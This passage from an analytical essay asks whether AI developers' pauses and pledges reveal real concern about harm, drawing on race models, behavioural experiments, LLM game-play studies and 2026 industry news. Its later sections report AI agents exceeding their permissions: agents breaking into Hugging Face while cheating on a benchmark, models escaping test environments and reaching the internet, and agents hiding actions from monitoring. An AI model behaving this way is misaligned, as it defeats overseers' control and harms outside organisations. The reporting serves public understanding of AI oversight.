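Now suppose both kinds of developer put that probability at 12%, and everyone expects the race to continue. As long as averse developers are rare, only they will stop first, so stopping first shows that a developer is averse. If firms had agreed to stop together, an ordinary firm would also stop at 12%, so stopping would not distinguish it from an averse one.

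A developer also has to judge a rival's silence against what it expected the rival to do. If it expected every firm to race forever, hearing nothing doesn't change its estimate that the rival is rational. If it expected rational firms to stop immediately, hearing nothing lowers that estimate. With an average delay of two years, a stop has a 37% chance of remaining unnoticed after two years. A developer that is still racing and began with an estimate of 50% would therefore lower it to 27%.

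For a developer that has stopped, the absence of a disaster is further evidence that its rival has stopped too. If the rival were still racing, two years would pass without a disaster only 14% of the time, whereas there is no danger if both have stopped. Two years with no news and no disaster are therefore 2.7 times as likely if the rival has stopped, which raises the estimated probability that it has from 50% to 73%. If news usually took only a month, two months of silence would instead lower that probability to about 14%, because the developer would probably have heard about a real stop by then.

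### If firms can pause and resume

Real developers can restart a training run. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their threshold does not apply in that case, because their proof assumes that stopping is permanent. Threats to resume could prolong a race, but they could also persuade firms to stop earlier. A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), takes up this possibility.

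Each firm now chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. Safety research raises the safe level, the highest capability that firms can reach without danger, at a constant speed *g* below 1. A disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm exceeds this level. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves, which means advancing together at speed *g*. Unlike in the first model, a firm above the safe level still causes danger while it pauses.

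A firm deploys a new system after a fixed lag *L*. Its rival sees the system only then, and the system affects profits and risk only from then on. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. The rival can then punish the firm by racing too, but it cannot take away that lead.

Suppose the hazard rate is a constant λ above the safe level. The value of cheating then simplifies to

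1/*a* − *e*^(−*aL*) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*)

where *a* = r − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = r − α + β + λ. Continued pacing is worth 1/(r − *g*(α − β)). With α and β as before, r = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 5.7, and the longest lag at which cheating doesn't pay is:

| Hazard rate above the safe level | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | None |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.14 | 8 months |
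| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

At 0.25 and above, exceeding the safe level is so dangerous that a firm gains nothing from it, even if its rival would keep pacing. Below 0.25, pacing depends on the threat that the rival will race in return. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so shorter lags make restraint possible but don't guarantee it.

In the first model, the lag hides restraint, and faster news makes it less dangerous to keep racing until there is proof. In the pacing model, the firms know each other's preferences and the lag hides violations, so shortening it leaves less to gain from cheating and never makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company. An observer can't infer a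 hidden dislike of disaster from pacing in this model, because both firms care only about profit and don't otherwise differ.

### Warnings that look like tactics

In *Racing to Ruin*, news that a rival has stopped is always true. Evidence about danger is easier to distort, and a developer may gain an advantage by persuading its rival to slow down. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two developers each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

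Developers that fear losing their position in the race may wait for too high a level of risk before acting, so even a compelling warning doesn't lead to joint action. A developer that discloses only its most alarming evidence can also undermine trust in everything it shares. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious, and that a developer always issues a warning when it has serious evidence and exaggerates half the time when it doesn't. After a warning, the rival should put the probability of serious danger at only one in three. The model implies that warnings are most credible when the recipient is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

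That solution may bring back the temptation to wait. Suppose that, in the race with a hazard rate of 1, a developer receives a report that its rival has stopped. If the report is false, the rival is a committed racer. When the developer expects no further evidence, it should stop at once if the report is at least 7% likely to be true. When it expects a conclusive inspection in a month on average, it should stop at once only if the report is at least 52% likely to be true. Otherwise, it should wait for the inspection. Better verification makes false reports less useful, but it also makes developers less likely to act on unverified ones.

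Once the other firm has stopped, a rational rival in this example gets 10 from stopping and only 1.67 from racing on alone, so it has no reason to send a false report. False claims of restraint are a greater problem earlier in a race, when the hazard rate is still low and the rival would gain by tricking the other firm into stopping permanently.

Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that if the winner takes nearly everything, a limited disaster would change little by itself, because the pressure to deploy first would remain. The disaster would have a decisive effect only if it led to new liability rules or to agreements to share the winner's gains. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a higher hazard rate always brings the stopping threshold forward, because a firm that stops keeps earning from its existing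 technology.

This result also depends on the danger ending when development stops. If instead the technology already built continued to threaten disaster, a firm that stopped would still face that risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm would then stop only when the growth rate of its profit was no higher than

λ′/(r + λ)

where λ′ is the speed at which the hazard rate is rising. In the numerical example, the hazard rate is constant, so this expression is zero and neither firm would ever choose to stop. Firms that already live with a high risk have less future profit to protect.

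### More than two developers

The result for when firms see a stop immediately extends to any number of firms. At the threshold, each firm knows that if it stops, the others will see it and stop in turn, until the last one has no reason to continue.

Doubts about rivals become more serious as the number of rivals grows, because the danger remains if even one is committed to racing. If a developer has four rivals and each is independently 80% likely to be rational, the chance that all four are rational is only 41%. A developer that stops first would also have to wait for every rival to learn that it had stopped.

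Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each developer races harder when there are more of them, as long as the total danger at a given level of research effort doesn't depend on their number. In an illustrative calibration, three racing developers pass through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, while a common limit on research would extend it to 69 months. One developer's restraint achieves much less than such a limit, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. In the two-firm model, one firm can end the race by stopping, because this gives a rational rival a reason to stop too.

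Gan also finds that openness could slow the race without any agreement. If every developer immediately published its findings about new capabilities, none could get ahead by working faster, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. They would then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Developers would have to share the research itself, whereas in the other models a developer learns only how far its rival has advanced or whether it has stopped.

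## What do experiments with people and language models show?

Outside the laboratory, observers rarely find out whether they judged an actor's preferences correctly. Experimenters can check more easily because they can choose what each player earns, announce which round is the last, or measure people's preferences before the game. They can then compare a player's early restraint with the player's later behaviour, or with what they already knew about the player.

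### Do people imitate trustworthy borrowers?

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory of imitation with an eight-round lending game. In each round, a lender decided whether to make a loan, and if so, the borrower decided whether to repay it. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but a small proportion had payoffs that made repaying the better choice.

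After many repetitions, ordinary borrowers did roughly what the theory predicts, repaying early and defaulting more towards the end, but they repaid more often, and until later in the game, than it predicts. Camerer and Weigelt found that this made sense if lenders believed there was a 17% chance that an ordinary borrower would prefer to repay despite the payoffs. They called this belief "homemade" because the players had brought it to the experiment themselves.

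A little extra trust can make imitation last longer. In the earlier game with ten partners, an unconcerned developer was certain to keep its first six agreements if partners initially saw a 10% chance that it was averse to harming them. If they also thought that 17% of the remaining developers would keep their agreements, the starting estimate would be about 25%, and an unconcerned developer would be certain to keep its first eight.

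A homemade belief of the right size could explain almost any excess cooperation, so the idea needed a test on new data. Cox, Jones and colleagues report in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma* (2015) that Camerer and Weigelt ran further experiments in which every borrower earned more by defaulting. The players' behaviour was surprisingly close to what the theory predicts for a homemade belief of 17%.

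Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, later obtained similar results with the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour did not change in the direction the theory predicts, and homemade beliefs of the kind Camerer and Weigelt had proposed could not explain why.

The theory makes quite strange predictions about such changes. Suppose that breaking an agreement became worth 12 to the developer with ten partners, instead of 10. In equilibrium, the developer would keep agreements exactly as often as before, but the last partner would share its research 50% of the time instead of 40%, because only then would the developer still be willing to randomise. Most people would instead expect the developer to break more agreements and its partners to become warier. Real players may not reason as the theory assumes, even if they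 understand the value of a good reputation. As a guide to interpreting restraint, the theory is therefore likely to be more reliable about the general pattern, in which imitation fades as the end approaches, than about how often imitators give in.

### Cooperation that survives exposure

Cox and colleagues tested the theory by removing the opportunity to imitate. In each of their game's ten rounds, one player moved first and the other responded. Each earned 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 12 and the cooperator earned nothing. A first mover interested only in money should therefore cooperate in the last round only if the second mover has at least a 4/7 chance of reciprocating.

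After five games, the participants played five more with new partners, and first movers could now see how the second mover had behaved in the earlier games. Nobody had known this would happen, so second movers had had no reason to behave well in the last rounds of those games, and many could no longer pass for people who always reciprocate. If early cooperation depended on that pretence, it should have collapsed.

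Cox and colleagues found that cooperation increased overall. First movers trusted partners with a cooperative record more, but didn't trust those with an uncooperative record any less. First movers who had rarely cooperated in the first five games tended to cooperate more in the next five, even with partners whose records were poor.

Cox and colleagues explain this with a model in which each player guesses how long the other will go on cooperating, instead of reasoning backwards from the end. The player then weighs the gain from defecting now against the cooperation that this would end. In this model, even players who think their partner is equally likely to start defecting in any round will cooperate until the second-last round. Other researchers had two-person teams play and found something similar in the messages between teammates. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents,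 but the researchers found no sign that the teams were trying to pass as players who always reciprocate.

If people think this way, a cooperative early move may show only that a player expects the other player to cooperate for a while. An observer could be wrong to attribute the move to concern for others or to a calculated attempt to look concerned.

Some people, however, do cooperate out of calculation. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens in which players could make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. Between a third and two thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so only if another round would follow, so someone who sees a second mover cooperate before the last round should put the chance that they would defect in the last round in the same range. In another experiment, by Brian Roe and Steven Wu, selfish employees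 imitated cooperative ones when employers could see each individual's record, but not when the records were private. This is good evidence that some people hold back only because others are watching.

### When one worker's conduct affects everyone's reputation

Experimenters have often seen people cooperate in anonymous labour markets, even though private records should remove the reason to build a reputation. Healy (2007), in *Group Reputations, Stereotypes, and Cooperation in a Repeated Labor Market*, suggests this can happen if employers think workers are alike. A lazy worker then makes employers more suspicious of all workers, which reduces the wages he or she can expect later.

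In his model, some workers reciprocate a high wage with high effort, while selfish workers would prefer to take the wage and do as little as possible. Let *p* be the firms' estimate that a worker is reciprocal, and *p*\* the lowest estimate at which a high wage is worth paying. There are *n* workers, and γ measures how strongly firms think that workers' types are correlated. If one worker takes a high wage and makes little effort, the firms' estimate for the next worker they hire falls to

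(1 − γ) × *p* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

A selfish worker has a reason to behave well only if shirking would lower firms' estimate of the chance that a worker is reciprocal to below *p*\*, the level at which they stop paying high wages. In Healy's numerical example, there are nine workers and *p*\* is 15.5%. If firms think that workers' types are unrelated, selfish workers imitate reciprocal ones until the last period only if *p*, the initial estimate, is between 15.5% and 17.4%. If *p* is lower, firms pay low wages anyway, and if it is higher, one worker who shirks doesn't damage the group's reputation enough to change that. With a correlation of 2/3 between workers' types, the upper limit rises to 52%.

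Healy ran five sessions with students at the California Institute of Technology, each with six firms and nine workers. In every three-minute period, firms offered wages, and each worker could accept one and then choose an effort level from 1 to 10. Payoffs were in an experimental currency, francs, with 12 usually worth a dollar. In the version that favoured cooperation, raising effort from 1 to 2 cost the worker 1 franc and gained the firm 9.6. In the unfavourable version, the same increase cost the worker 3 francs and gained the firm 8.8, and generous wages cost the firm much more.

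In the favourable version, workers accepted 161 wage offers before the last period. The average wage was 69, and the lowest acceptable wage was 30. Workers made more than the minimum effort in 138 of these cases (86%). In the last period, 13 of 18 workers made the minimum effort. Some of the 18 had received low wages, but only five of the 11 who had received more than 30 made more than the minimum effort.

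These figures suggest that early effort revealed little about whether a worker was reciprocal. Suppose that 5/11 of the workers, or 45%, were truly reciprocal and always made more than the minimum effort. Since 86% of all workers did so in the earlier periods, seeing a worker do so would raise the probability that the worker was reciprocal only from 45% to 53%. This estimate is rough because so few people took part, and Healy calculates that the true share of reciprocal workers could be anywhere from 28% to 72%.

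In the unfavourable version, selfish workers should imitate reciprocal ones only if firms think at least 86% of workers are reciprocal. Workers made the minimum effort in 60% of all cases and in every case in the last period. One group played the unfavourable version for six periods and then, unexpectedly, the favourable one for six more. They made the minimum effort in 23 of 35 cases in the first half and 10 of 36 in the second. Most of these workers would have seemed selfish to someone who watched only the first half, but not to someone who watched only the second.

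The experiment supports imitation more strongly than stereotyping. Healy did not measure how strongly firms believed workers' types were correlated, and his theory requires that belief only when workers are anonymous. Cooperation was also greater when firms could identify workers, although identification should have made no difference if stereotyping was strong enough. Workers did not behave as if they each had one fixed type, either. In the unfavourable version, 20 of the 26 workers who received an offer above the lowest acceptable wage responded with minimum effort at least once, but only five did so every time. Healy suggests that a more accurate model would let people switch between selfishness and fairness.

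### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, measured people's attitudes to risk before giving them an opportunity to show restraint. They recruited pairs of participants online to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, under these rules:

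- Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
- Each company earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 points and the Safe one 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, there was a 20% chance that it would end.
- The company that had advanced further won 100 points. After a tie, each company got 50.
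- A company that had won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, choosing Unsafe in half the rounds gave the winner a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept its few points and faced no risk. The players could see each other's previous choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. A hundred points were worth £2.

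Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected the gambles to predict who would choose Unsafe. The results supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and 64% of the time in a 10% group that the researchers added later. One of the paper's captions reverses this difference. The 10% group also differed in other ways. For example, 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences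 between the groups were not statistically significant after adjustment for nationality and other characteristics.

The opponent's last move predicted choices better. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a probability of 45% to 65%. But Fernández Domingos and Han had also registered an analysis in advance that allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the corresponding estimate was less than half as large as in their main analysis and just missed statistical significance.

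The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, a barely significant result (*p* = 0.048). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate linked a lead to slightly more Unsafe play. An analysis looking for a single effect across all situations found no clear one. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they searched for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and that the patterns do not show what caused participants' choices.

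### Why Safe choices did not reveal attitudes to risk

People's choices of gamble did not predict Unsafe choices, whether or not the analysis accounted for previous moves and race position. The estimates were slightly the opposite of what was expected, with people who had chosen riskier gambles a little less likely to choose Unsafe. In the fullest analysis, the margin of error allows the odds of an Unsafe choice to be at most about 20% higher for people who chose the riskiest gamble than for people who chose the safest. An observer who tried to identify the risk-averse participants by counting their Safe choices would have done no better than guessing.

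This is partly because one choice among six gambles is a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk, and the stakes were only a few pounds. But the rules also make it difficult to say which opening move a cautious person should choose. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. The average earnings from four simple plans are:

| Plan | Opponent always chooses Safe | Opponent always chooses Unsafe |
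|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | 99 | 6.8 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | 24 | 16.6 |
| Always Unsafe | 12 | 6.8 |

If the opponent always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race with only a 10% risk of a setback. If the opponent always chooses Unsafe, the best plan is to open with Safe and then choose Unsafe every time, because a player who stays half a step behind deliberately loses the race and avoids the setback. A player who cares only about money may therefore open with either move, depending on what it expects its opponent to do. An observer could learn more from the opening move about that expectation than about the player's attitude to risk.

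The opening move predicted later behaviour to some extent. In the simplest analysis, participants who opened with Unsafe had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe in any later round than those who opened with Safe. For example, if people who opened with Safe later chose Unsafe 55% of the time, those who opened with Unsafe would do so 62% of the time. Once the analysis included previous moves and race position, the association was smaller and no longer significant at the usual level. A first move can therefore weakly predict what someone will do next without being evidence of the preference that an observer wants to know.

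The experiment does not show whether early restraint can reveal an aversion to harming others. A setback hurt only the company that suffered it, and the gambles measured how people felt about risks to themselves. Choosing Safe therefore protected no one else, though it did increase the opponent's earnings in that round and its chance of winning.

### Language models in the same race

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, can play the same game if a program gives it the rules and the state of the race in a written prompt and asks for a move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the human participants. Each model played against copies of itself, and the comparison used 60 records of play per model and 340 from people.

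For five of the models, Pham and colleagues give the share of Unsafe choices at each level of risk. The human figures below leave out the first round, and the theoretical prediction comes from a model in which more successful strategies spread through a population:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
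| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Theoretical prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

On average, the other two models were more cautious than people. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time. The average for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because the model chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Someone who saw its races at only one risk level would misjudge how cautious it is overall.

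Pham and colleagues found that people varied more than the copies of any one model. They used the human records to define four patterns of play, based on features such as the opening move and the response to an opponent. They assigned 39% of people to the pattern they call "cautious starter", along with 99% of GPT-5-nano's records, 78% of Claude Sonnet 5's, and 2% or fewer of each of the three Gemini models'. These percentages are rough because the four patterns overlap considerably. A separate analysis grouped similar records without using these patterns. All eleven groups included people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three of them.

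A model's early moves therefore help identify which model is playing. Using only the first five rounds, a simple statistical classifier correctly identified which of the eight populations a player came from 39% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. It identified Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 97% of cases but people in only 33%, because different people resembled different models.

Healy's idea that one worker's conduct is evidence about all the others therefore seems to fit language models better than it fits workers. If one copy of GPT-5-nano plays cautiously, another copy with the same prompt probably will too. Such a correlation would let an observer learn about a model from a few copies, as long as the prompt and the game stay the same.

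### Does a language model have a type of its own?

A small change to the prompt can greatly change how a model plays. Pham and colleagues added a description of a company executive with one of six attitudes to risk, based on the gambles in the human experiment. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most adventurous raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the average share was between 49% and 62%, whichever gamble they had chosen.

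A model's restraint can be very good evidence of its instructions. In races with more than two companies, GPT-5.4-nano chose Safe 97% of the time with the two most cautious descriptions and less than 1% of the time with the two most adventurous, so a Safe choice was more than a hundred times as likely with a cautious description. For GPT-5-nano the figures were 93% and 42%, so a Safe choice was only 2.2 times as likely. In both cases, the choice is evidence of what the prompt's writer wanted. That may be all an observer needs to know about a deployed system, but it does not show that the model has preferences of its own.

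Without any such description, each model might still have a stable tendency. To show this, researchers would have to find the same tendency when they describe the game differently. Pham and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. They told the story of the race in eight ways and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Qwen's opening moves agreed across the paired versions of the story, but its later play differed from a neutral version by up to 34 percentage points. Six of the stories changed the model's behaviour when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. An observer who saw only the opening moves would have missed these differences.

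The letters may matter because Qwen did not follow the game well. In a separate test with 685 answers, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. When the prompt included the immediate consequences of each move, the share of Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, although the margins of error overlap. A player that cannot work out the consequences of its choices may choose Safe for reasons other than disliking risk. These results concern one small model. The other seven may understand the game much better, but this cannot be determined from their Unsafe rates alone.

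The number of rivals also seems to affect play. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 54% of the time against one opponent, but between 84% and 87% of the time against two, three or four. Adding rivals also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so Pham and colleagues do not attribute the difference to group size alone. Still, anyone who had estimated this model's "type" from two-player races would have greatly underestimated how often it chose Unsafe in larger ones.

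Pham and colleagues describe their results as patterns specific to particular models, prompts and settings, and do not claim to have measured stable preferences. In their experiment, all companies had the same payoffs and could see one another's records, so a model had no private information to signal by opening with Safe.

An earlier study of repeated games, by Elif Akata and others (2025), comes closer to testing whether models can draw inferences from an opponent's behaviour. A model could predict its opponent's pattern of play without immediately acting on the prediction. Coordination and scores improved when the researchers asked for the prediction before the move. A language model that fails to respond to another player's early restraint may therefore have recognised the pattern without using it to choose its own move.

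## What do AI developers' pauses and pledges reveal?

Experimenters set their players' payoffs, but nobody outside an AI company knows what it would gain by releasing a system or lose by holding it back. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own announcements. An observer judging what a pause or pledge reveals about a developer's preferences can ask what outsiders could see, what the developer gave up, whether a developer that didn't mind causing harm would have done the same, and how easily the developer could reverse the decision.

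### A delayed chatbot and a system card

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. For example, a public commitment to test models ties a developer's hands, while money spent on making models easier to interpret is a reducible cost. One case study compares two developers of large language models, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but did not release it until another company had released a similar product. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a long document describing the risks testers had found and what the company had done about them.

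CSET judged Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude a more successful signal than OpenAI's GPT-4 system card. Anthropic had given up possible revenue to avoid encouraging a rush to release AI models. OpenAI had set off such a rush by releasing ChatGPT a few months before GPT-4, and this overshadowed the system card.

The delay is weaker evidence than it first appears. Few outsiders could see it at the time, and most learned about it from Anthropic, which had an interest in looking careful. Its value as evidence depends on the loss Anthropic expected in 2022, when nobody knew how popular chatbots would become, even though ChatGPT's later success suggests the actual loss was large. A small company with little computing power might also have waited for other reasons. CSET called the lost revenue an installment cost, but unlike the senders in Quek's scheme, Anthropic could have stopped losing revenue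 at any time by releasing Claude.

Anyone could read the GPT-4 system card, and OpenAI could not take back what it had disclosed. But publishing the card was a much smaller sacrifice than a long delay, and an unconcerned developer might have published one too, to warn customers or forestall critics. The card was therefore better evidence about GPT-4 than about OpenAI's preferences.

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will make the sender lose something if it backs down. Neither case fits this definition well, since neither company had made a promise it could break. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may weigh the costs differently from governments.

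### A promise that its author could rewrite

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

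Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The newsletter Transformer took a bleaker view in an article headlined *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

The change is weak evidence of what Anthropic wants, because both kinds of developer could have made it. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a firm loses profit without preventing the disaster if it stops and its rival never does, so a developer that dreads disaster has a reason to make its promise conditional. An unconcerned developer would also drop the promise once keeping it looked expensive.

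Anthropic's later change to its policy suggests that its original promise was a weak signal of concern about safety. Anthropic could rewrite the policy itself, so breaking the promise brought only criticism and lost trust. An unconcerned developer could have made the same promise in 2023, when the most dangerous capabilities it covered were still some way off, and planned to amend it later.

A conditional promise also depends on who decides whether its condition has been met. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Without outside reviewers, the public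 would have had only Anthropic's judgement about whether the threshold had been crossed.

### Pausing after an incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes. Claude models had also escaped from supposedly sealed tests and entered the systems of outside organisations. Several pauses followed:

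- **August, OpenAI.** After an unreleased model escaped its test environment, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, for models intended for deployment.
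- **August, Anthropic.** In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.
- **September, OpenAI.** A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.
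- **September, OpenAI.** Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed news that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Even an unconcerned company would have had good reasons to take most of these steps. Break-ins by its agents could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into AI companies by the end of September, and California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

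Some invented figures illustrate how much such pressure matters. Suppose the initial estimate that a developer is averse is one in three, and that after a public break-in an averse developer would pause with probability 0.95 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.8. A pause would then raise the estimate to only 37%, while carrying on would lower it to 11%. If the probabilities of pausing without an incident were 0.3 for an averse developer and 0.05 for an unconcerned one, a pause would raise the estimate to 75%.

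The timing of the September pause counts slightly in OpenAI's favour. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, so it began on 20 September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to the same day, and OpenAI reported it publicly only some days later. OpenAI was therefore not responding to an outcry over this escape, but it was already under close scrutiny after the summer and could expect the escape to become known.

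OpenAI had also made commitments to state attorneys general about this kind of decision when it restructured, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The nonprofit that controls the company's safety decisions is accountable for how quickly training resumes, and the group saw early signs that the nonprofit's oversight was inadequate. If those commitments influenced the pause, they are another explanation for it besides a dislike of harm.

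It is just as hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, and OpenAI used them for repairs it needed anyway. As The Tribune reports, the company had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. A company that cared only about protecting its secrets would also want to close those gaps. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the result as stronger containment for frontier training, which is useful to the company as well as to the public.

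OpenAI reversed the pause easily, and outsiders didn't see it happen. It resumed training on 1 October but didn't disclose this until 23 October, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. A rival that had stopped in response would have stayed paused for those three weeks, not knowing that OpenAI had resumed.

Outsiders also could not easily check OpenAI's repairs to its safeguards. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

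An earlier case is harder to explain by public pressure. On 7 April 2026, before either company's break-ins became public, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release the model generally because it considered the model's ability to attack computer systems too dangerous. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland's DGI, describes how Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare before other developers had similar models.

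Anthropic gave up general sales of the model, at least for a time, though nobody was demanding it. But a company unconcerned about harm might have done the same because it feared liability for attacks carried out with its model, or wanted the attention that a model too dangerous to sell would attract. Restricting access also left Anthropic free to use the model itself. At most, the decision is evidence that Anthropic dislikes misuse by others. It doesn't show how Anthropic would weigh the risk of causing an accident itself against the risk of falling behind.

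### Work that continued behind the pauses

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September 2026 for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks from mid-August to late October, found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to AI. It also said that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration.

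Much of this progress was invisible from outside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models responsible were unreleased, and their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October. At least some frontier training therefore continued around the time of Anthropic's pause on higher-risk environments. The pause may still have been real and useful, but outsiders who heard only about the pause could not have judged how much it slowed the company.

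A developer that calls for restraint but keeps racing may still be sincere. Amodei asked the industry to slow down together, and a developer that feared disaster might keep racing until the others agreed. An unconcerned developer might make the same appeal for publicity, confident that its rivals would refuse. Neither would slow down alone, so we can't distinguish them by whether they keep racing.

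The redactions in METR's report are equally ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons: the information was commercially sensitive, and publishing it could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. An unconcerned company could redact the evidence for the first reason alone, and an averse one for the second. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

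### A pledge matched on the same day

In the same September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

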